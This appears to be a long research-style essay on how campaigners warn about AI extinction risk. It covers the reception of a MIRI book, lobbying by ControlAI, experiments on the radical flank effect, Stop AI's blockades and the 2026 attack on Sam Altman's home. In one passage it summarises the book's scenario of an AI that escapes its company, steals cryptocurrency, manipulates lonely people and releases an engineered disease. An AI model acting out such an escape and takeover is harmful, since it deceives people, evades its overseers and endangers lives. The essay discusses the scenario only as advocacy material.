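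A commenter on the LessWrong post *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* said that a title like this makes people check whether a crank wrote the book, and that good endorsements are among the fastest ways to reassure them. If so, a blunt title makes the choice of messenger matter more.

The book reached number seven on the New York Times list of print and electronic nonfiction and number eight among hardcovers, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported early ratings of 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads, though people who rate a book about extinction in its first weeks are probably already sympathetic. Soares had ended his post on courage by asking people to order the book, and one mocking reader called it a "nice racket". In a fundraising appeal that December,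 MIRI (2025) wrote that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it had brought in. The appeal raised just over $1.8 million of its $6 million target and secured all the matching money on offer.

Journalists were divided over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual and reading it to being stuck with irritating students on their first mushroom trip, according to a copy of the book's Wikipedia article. David Shariatmadari of The Guardian found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought that anyone who cares about the future should read it. Marche's comparisons make the book sound deluded, which is the reaction that critics of SIAI had warned about in 2010.

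Alexander would recommend the book to ordinary readers, but thought some of its drama did unnecessary harm. In its central story, an AI hacks its way out of a company, steals cryptocurrency, recruits lonely people who think it is their boyfriend and releases an engineered disease. He thought each twist gives readers another chance to decide the whole thing sounds crazy. He also wished the authors had said less about bombing rogue data centres. Their critics love to quote that part, and the authors could simply have said they would follow the usual methods of arms control.

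Advocates could follow Alexander's advice without hiding anything, because they can be completely open about a belief and still choose which parts to emphasise. A story that needs fewer surprising events is also more believable, as well as less strange. But Alexander was cautious about his own judgement. He had once doubted that writing Harry Potter fan fiction was a good use of Yudkowsky's time, and he admits that he was badly wrong.

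### Did the book change any official's position?

MIRI says that several members of Congress, whom it doesn't name, told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but that it "remains to be seen" how much of this will lead to action. In June 2025 Soares wrote that none of the members who had praised the book privately were yet willing to endorse it publicly. Still, MIRI's bluntness hasn't prevented it from getting a hearing with legislators. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in late 2025, according to MIRI (2025).

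By September 2026, both Republicans Soares had quoted sounded different. Cruz said on television that "this is scary stuff", according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Vance, by then vice president, told AI companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But neither man seems to have credited the book. If any writing influenced Vance, it may have been *AI 2027*, which he had read. Alexander helped write that scenario and regards it as deliberately moderate and boring.

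The book had already been on sale for a year when Congress suddenly changed, so events are a better explanation. Hindustan Times links the change to Jacob Coxon's resignation, and quotes the policy adviser Sam Silverman, who said most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) also describes alarm in Congress after warnings from Anthropic insiders that week.

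Coxon's resignation can't explain everything. On the day he announced it, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) was already reporting on bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligent AI. Their sponsors must have started earlier, perhaps because of the Hugging Face break-in, the book or years of lobbying. The book may also have prepared people to take the break-in and the resignation seriously, but nobody can show this from the order of events. After the book was published, MIRI wrote that it still needed to hire somebody to measure which arguments work.

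### Asking for less, and the fear of speaking too soon

California provides good evidence for gradual persuasion. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its sponsor, Scott Wiener, returned with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Legislators could vote for it without believing that AI might cause human extinction, because the law treats an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as a catastrophe.

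This supports the friend's view that a weaker bill could pass. It doesn't refute Soares, because his concern is whether a law would prevent extinction, and publishing safety plans probably wouldn't. Alexander reports that MIRI sees such measures as wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. The case for gradual persuasion depends on small laws leading to bigger ones, and it would take years to see whether they do. Small laws might also give politicians an excuse to stop there.

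Campaigners can make a modest request, such as asking for published safety plans, without looking suspicious if they also say that AI might kill everyone and that the plans are a first step that won't be enough. Soares's objection applies to people who ask for the first step without saying where they want it to lead.

Some advocates have worried more about timing than wording. In 2023, soon after hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction, one member of the AI safety community warned that the campaign might have succeeded too soon. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. He feared that by about 2028 people would remember the alarm of 2023 as an embarrassment, and that the politicians who had risked their reputations on it would be hard to convince again just as the real danger began. He wanted advocates to say plainly that nobody knew when such AI would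 arrive and that it might take decades.

Several people replied that AI would continue to do impressive and unsettling things, so nobody would think the advocates had cried wolf. Another commenter still worried that people who had enjoyed years of useful AI might conclude that the "doomers" had slowed down something wonderful for nothing.

People who weren't worried have been right so far, though the Hugging Face break-in made the warnings of 2023 look more plausible, and AI still gets a lot of attention. But Coxon's warning mentioned the end of the decade, and millions of people may remember that if 2030 passes safely. Advocates lose very little by leaving out the date, and they can do so easily even if they are blunt about the risk.

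### Starting from jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that advocates should start with nearer harms, because years of warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and messages about jobs and children did best in their test. They identify two groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", as the most receptive and the most likely to take civic action. They expect campaigns about nearer harms to make AI matter more to voters, who would then demand rules that also reduce the larger risks.

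Some online creators whom AI safety groups support already work this way. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship whose members had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, whether automation or catastrophe. One member, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok mainly about work. About 70% of her audience are women, many from the African diaspora, and she thinks they might not otherwise hear from the AI safety movement.

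The objection to campaigning on jobs because extinction polls badly is that it hides the real reason for the campaign. Soares says people can sense this, but he offers no measurements. A campaigner who truly cares about unemployment can mention it first without deceiving anyone, but one who would drop the subject if extinction polled better is misleading supporters about what they have joined, even if every statement about jobs is true.

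When a campaign is found to have hidden its real purpose, how many supporters it loses depends on why they joined. Suppose that, out of 1,000 listeners, an open campaign about extinction wins 100 supporters and a campaign about jobs wins 150. If everyone later learns the second campaign's real purpose and 20% of its supporters leave, it still has 120. If 80% leave, it has only 30. The jobs campaign keeps more supporters than the open one has as long as fewer than a third leave.

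People who want protection for their jobs may not care what else worries the organisers, so the group could lose few supporters if they learned that its main concern is extinction. Researchers could easily test this by showing everyone the same advertisement about jobs, telling half of them about the group's main concern, and comparing how many in each half would sign its petition. They could also test an advertisement that mentions both concerns from the start, which might keep most of the supporters attracted by the jobs message without any risk of exposure.

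Coalitions can avoid the problem by letting members support the same goals for different reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck, Bernie Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank all endorsed a declaration with priorities such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". They don't all fear extinction, and they don't have to pretend that they do.

### ControlAI's briefings and videos

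ControlAI combines a blunt warning with careful lobbying. Its website, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with the statement that top experts consider AI an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war. Leticia García Martínez, who briefed British politicians for the group, wrote in May 2025 that she had met more than 70 of them since late 2024. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were in the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. That December, The Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

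Some of them soon asked for more. In February 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, called for a moratorium and named ControlAI among those who had demanded a ban (Hunt, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said a ban was not the right approach.

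The briefings clearly achieved something, since few advocacy groups see their own text introduced in Parliament. They also show that politicians will publicly support a group that talks about extinction. But 70 politicians are only about one in twenty members of the two houses, and those who agreed to a briefing may have been worried already. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills of this kind rarely become law and that this one, which has its second reading on 13 November, is unlikely to get much further without the government's backing.

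ControlAI was blunt about the danger throughout but raised its request in stages, from binding rules to a ban. The support it gained in Parliament suggests that a campaign can frighten people from the start and still begin with a request they can easily accept. Soares and his friend had argued as though a campaign must be equally bold about the danger and the request.

Its work with the public is harder to judge. Its paid videos with YouTube creators draw far more views than its own channel, but mostly because the creators already have large audiences, who would have watched a video on another subject too. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes one title, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". It is as alarming as any of MIRI's, but it also offers something quick and easy to do. Research on fear appeals suggests that this combination is sensible, provided that the action is worth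 taking.

### Do officials and the public need different messages?

Officials need more detail than the public does. A voter can support stopping superintelligence without knowing how to define it, but Sobel had to put a definition in his bill. His definition covers AI that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can displace or circumvent "relevant human authorities", and it doesn't require anyone to predict extinction. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 23 September defines superintelligence partly as AI able to "destroy or disempower humanity", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

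National security may also be a better argument to make to officials. *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), an opinion piece in The Jakarta Post, argues that once governments see AI as a security issue, they become more willing to restrict it despite the economic cost. This is a prediction, but it is at least consistent with how the security professionals who read Soares's book responded.

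Officials have their own reasons to say one thing in private and another in public. The members of Congress who praised the book but wouldn't endorse it presumably feared what voters or colleagues would think. If so, a public campaign can help without changing any official's mind, by making it safer for officials to say what they already believe. By September 2026 Sanders was telling reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel".

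Advocates can't count on keeping their message for officials separate from their message for the public. Soares wrote publicly about what an official had told him over dinner, without naming the official. Coxon said publicly that executives sound calmer to the press than they do in private. Trippenbach and colleagues published their plan to use concern about jobs and children to build support for rules on larger risks, so critics can quote it to accuse such a campaign of hiding its motives. A message for either group is safe only if the other could read it without feeling deceived.

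ControlAI mostly passes this test. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, warns of both extinction and threats to national security in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article for the British radio station LBC. He also says openly that ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. He gives officials and the public different amounts of detail, but neither group would be surprised by what he tells the other.

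Even so, a campaigner's words can change meaning once politicians use them. On 22 September President Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and said that US government documents would now use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams said it was apparent that he didn't know the word had a specific meaning. Miotti wants to ban superintelligence and leave most other AI alone. If Trump's usage catches on, voters may think Miotti wants to ban all AI.

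## Do radical voices help or harm the rest of the movement?

MIRI and ControlAI want to ban superintelligence, but they campaign for the ban with books, briefings and videos. A smaller group, Stop AI, has chained shut the doors of OpenAI's headquarters. In April 2026, a man who had reportedly written about "impending extinction" allegedly attacked the home of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman. Few advocates have done anything like this, but the public may judge all of them partly by those who have.

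A movement's radicals can raise or lower support for its moderates, which is known as the radical flank effect. A group that lobbies politicians may gain support because it looks reasonable next to one that blocks roads. But people may also assume that everyone in the movement resembles the road-blockers, and trust them all less.

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" after studying donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. NationofChange's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022) presents his work as evidence that radicals help moderates. Historical cases can't show whether this is true, though, because radicals sometimes turn to extreme tactics when moderates are already winning the public's attention. In such cases, the moderates' success would be a cause of the radicalism rather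 than a result.

### Separating tactics from aims

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two online experiments on 2,772 people. Everyone read about two groups in the same movement. The description of the second, moderate group was always the same. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had moderate or radical aims, and whether it used peaceful or extreme tactics.

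The first experiment was about animal rights. The first group had either a moderate aim, better conditions on factory farms, or a radical one, getting people to stop eating animals. It used either peaceful tactics, which were marches and teach-ins, or extreme ones, which included blocking traffic, dousing streets with blood and sometimes advocating violence. The second experiment was about climate change. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year, and its extreme tactics included damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

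| Rating of the moderate group | Animal rights (1–7): other group peaceful | Animal rights: other group extreme | Climate (100-point scale): other group peaceful | Climate: other group extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seemed | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| How much people identified with it | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for it | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | Not measured | Not measured | 48.9 | 53.1 |

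When one group used extreme tactics, the moderate group looked less radical and support for it rose slightly, by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. Extreme tactics also reduced support for the group that used them, from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal rights experiment. Radical aims reduced that group's support even more (from 4.46 to 2.53) but made no reliable difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. Republicans and Democrats reacted in much the same way.

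Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may favour this result, because people read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily compare them. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a lobbying group in June may remember only that both were concerned with AI. The moderates' opponents also had no chance to claim that the two groups were the same. Because everyone read about two groups, the experiments don't show whether moderates would do better alongside radicals or alone.

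In other experiments, extreme tactics also hurt the people who used them, but the damage to the cause varied. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. People supported a movement less when its protesters blocked highways or vandalised property. They considered these actions immoral, felt less connected to the movement and identified with it less. In five of the six experiments, support for the movement's central cause also fell.

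By contrast, Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for climate policies or for animal rights in general. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme climate protests hurt the activists' image but not the wider cause. The results may differ because people in the 2020 experiments judged a movement by the only protesters they had read about. Support for the climate cause might also have held up because most people already have a settled view on climate change, which they may not have on AI.

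*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from experiments using fake newspaper articles. In a British experiment on university catering (485 people), the presence of radicals raised support for moderates. In an American experiment on fracking (455 people), it lowered support for the radicals instead. The effect on moderates in these experiments is therefore more often positive than negative, but it isn't reliable.

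### When a protest makes the news

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. In a 2024 study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest. They linked greater awareness of Just Stop Oil to greater support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, within two weeks. This is the best evidence that a radical group can increase support for a moderate one outside an experiment. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to hear about the protest, and a United Nations climate summit was under way at the time. People who followed the news closely could have learned about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth without the first causing the second.

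James Ozden, who worked on that study, makes a related objection to the 2020 experiments in a critique titled *Feinberg et al., 2020*. The experimenters showed every participant a protest, whether peaceful or extreme, but in real life extreme protests get far more coverage. Suppose a march reaches 10,000 people and wins two supporters per thousand, or 20 in total. A blockade that wins only one per thousand but reaches a million people wins 1,000. But if the blockade instead loses one supporter per thousand, the movement loses 1,000. Ozden's objection therefore holds only if hearing about the blockade makes people more supportive on average.

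### Stop AI's blockades and MIRI's ban

MIRI has a radical aim, a worldwide halt to AI development, but doesn't use radical tactics such as blockades. Some advocates hope that its demand will make a mild law on safety reports look like a sensible compromise, while others fear that it will make the law's supporters look like extremists. Simpson and colleagues' results give little support to either view, since radical aims didn't change support for moderate groups. But they measured support for groups, not bills, and a legislator choosing between two bills may think differently. The public may not even consider a halt radical, since more Americans in the September 2026 Politico poll wanted to pause AI development than to continue it.

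Stop AI has both radical demands and radical tactics. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, the group wants a permanent, international ban on developing AI and describes its protests as nonviolent. On 22 February 2025, its members chained and locked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. A jury convicted one of them, a retired teacher called Wynd Kaufmyn, of four misdemeanours, one of which the judge later dismissed. She began a two-week jail sentence in August 2026 and expected to serve seven days.

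In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, extreme tactics raised support for the moderates less when the group using them also had radical aims. In the animal rights experiment, the gain was 0.42 points if that group's aims were moderate, but only 0.05 if they were radical. In the climate experiment, the gain was 5.1 points with moderate aims and 2.6 with radical ones. Chance could explain both differences. If they are real, a group like Stop AI would help the moderates less than a group that blocked doors for a moderate demand.

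Stop AI may also be too small to help or harm the rest of the movement much, since the Just Stop Oil result depended on people becoming more aware of the radicals. About 20 people came when Stop AI announced Kaufmyn's sentence outside San Francisco's City Hall, and Gazetteer SF writes that the group has struggled to attract support in the city.

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, has a milder aim than Stop AI. It wants a temporary pause and an international safety agency, and would let companies train powerful systems again once they could guarantee safety. But some respected researchers sided with Kaufmyn. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified in her defence, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal said she could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. Their support gives expert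 backing to people who may seem to lack expertise. It also makes less clear the contrast between moderates and radicals that helped the moderates in the experiments, and makes it easier for an opponent to describe professors and blockaders as one group.

Wennerberg mentions that some Stop AI members have been arrested for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates, and that some lived in homeless shelters when they moved to Oakland to join the campaign. Like Jacob Coxon's lost shares, these sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity but not of expertise.

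In late 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its founders after he allegedly punched another leader during a dispute. He then disappeared, and Stop AI warned OpenAI and the police that he might attack the company. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack took place. By warning the company it was campaigning against, Stop AI probably showed its opposition to violence more convincingly than any statement could have.

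### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone set fire to an exterior gate at Altman's house in San Francisco. Less than an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt.

Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that described AI as a danger to humanity and threatened Altman and other AI executives. According to authorities cited in Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), he wrote that if he was going to advocate crimes, he must "show that I am fully sincere in my message". If he did write this, he was treating violence as a way to gain credibility. But violence could only show how strongly he held his belief, not whether it was true. Kaufmyn also wanted to show how serious she was, but she accepted a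 punishment and didn't try to hurt anyone.

The suspect's lawyer gave a different explanation, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). She said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, and that he acted because of a mental health crisis, with no desire to harm. His parents said his mental health problems had begun only recently. The district attorney called it a targeted attack, and an FBI official said it had been planned.

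In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges including the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. He also faces federal charges. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said that he had acute psychosis at the time and was now getting treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, usually treatment instead of prosecution, but that the defence was not seeking it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

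Advocacy groups condemned the attack quickly. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said the same day that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate about AI. PauseAI said that the suspect had no role in the group, but that he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said that one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Publishing these details gave critics something to quote, but PauseAI would have lost far more trust if a journalist had found the messages first. OpenAI said that it welcomed a good-faith debate but that violence had no place in a democracy (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail*).

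### Does talk of extinction make violence more likely?

Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, a July article for Tech Policy Press, that apocalyptic rhetoric can make violence more likely. She writes that people who believe the end is near accept greater risks, become more willing to support or commit extreme acts, and can come to feel that ordinary moral rules don't apply. Her examples include the Islamic State, white supremacists who try to hasten society's collapse, and Ted Kaczynski, who bombed people for nearly 20 years because he thought modern technology was leading to disaster. She also discusses two cases involving AI. The Zizians are a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence. The suspect in the Altman case had told a podcast before the attack that AI would probably end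 the human race.

Abrams blames company heads more than campaigners, since Altman and Elon Musk have both talked publicly about AI causing catastrophe. She wants them to be open about the risks but to base what they say on "facts and not fear".

All her cases involve people who became violent, so they can't show how often apocalyptic beliefs lead to violence. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said we are living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anyone. However, unlike the belief that God will end the world, warnings about AI describe a disaster that a few identifiable people are bringing closer and could stop, which gives an angry or unwell listener someone to target.

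An advocate who believes that AI may kill everyone can reply that the public has a right to know. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than any attack, and a warning isn't shown to be false when someone who believes it commits a crime. Critics could use the same accusation to silence anyone who reports a serious danger, whether or not the danger exists. This reply extends the case for bluntness to the question of violence, and its main claim is right. Abrams herself says that AI leaders must be transparent.

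The remaining dispute is about how to say it, and her advice on this is hard to follow. She objects, for example, to Altman's remark to a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". It is difficult to imagine a calmer warning, and if this one is too apocalyptic, someone who believes in the danger can say almost nothing about it.

But advocates shouldn't treat every complaint about their language as censorship. Calling a named executive a murderer gives listeners a target without adding any information about the risk. Advocates can drop language like that without hiding any belief about AI. They can also explain that violence is wrong and would fail because other companies would keep building AI. And they can suggest lawful things to do, as research on fear appeals recommends. None of this is sure to work. According to his lawyer, the suspect had already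 argued for peaceful measures.

### What research can say about causes

Researchers can't ethically expose people to rhetoric to see whether they become violent, so experiments measure attitudes instead. The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe reported in 2014 that mildly violent metaphors, such as talk of fighting, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. This suggests that rhetoric can affect a few listeners even when it leaves most unmoved. But very few people who say in surveys that violence is justified ever commit any. Sean Westwood and colleagues argued in 2022 that such surveys also exaggerate support for violence, because the questions are vague and some respondents aren't paying attention. Kalmoe's finding also may not apply to forecasts of extinction, which need not mention fighting.

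Court records can show what a suspect read and what reasons he gave, but not what he would have done if he had never heard of AI risk. That is especially hard to judge if he was psychotic, because someone in that state might have fixated on a different fear.

Attacks are also too rare for statistics to help much. Suppose there is an average of one attack every two years without apocalyptic language and one every year with it. The chance of exactly one attack in a given year is then about 30% without the language and 37% with it. Someone who thought it equally likely that the language doubles the danger or has no effect should, after a year with one attack, put the chance that it doubles the danger at about 55%. The April attack is therefore very weak evidence for Abrams's argument, and a year without attacks would be only slightly stronger evidence against it.

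The effect on public opinion would be much easier to measure, but not from the polls described above, which were taken later in 2026. Pollsters didn't ask about the attack, and by September the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation had given people other reasons to change their minds. To measure the effect, pollsters could have asked the same people about AI safety groups and AI laws shortly before and after 10 April, and asked in the second poll whether they had heard of the attack.

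The radical flank experiments are a poor substitute for direct evidence because participants read about organised groups, not one man accused of attempted murder. In those experiments, moderates gained support even when the radical group threw stones or advocated violence. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates may benefit from drawing attention to groups with more radical tactics. But an AI safety group that did this after an attack to look reasonable by comparison would be using a crime as publicity, and people who noticed would have good reason to stop trusting it.
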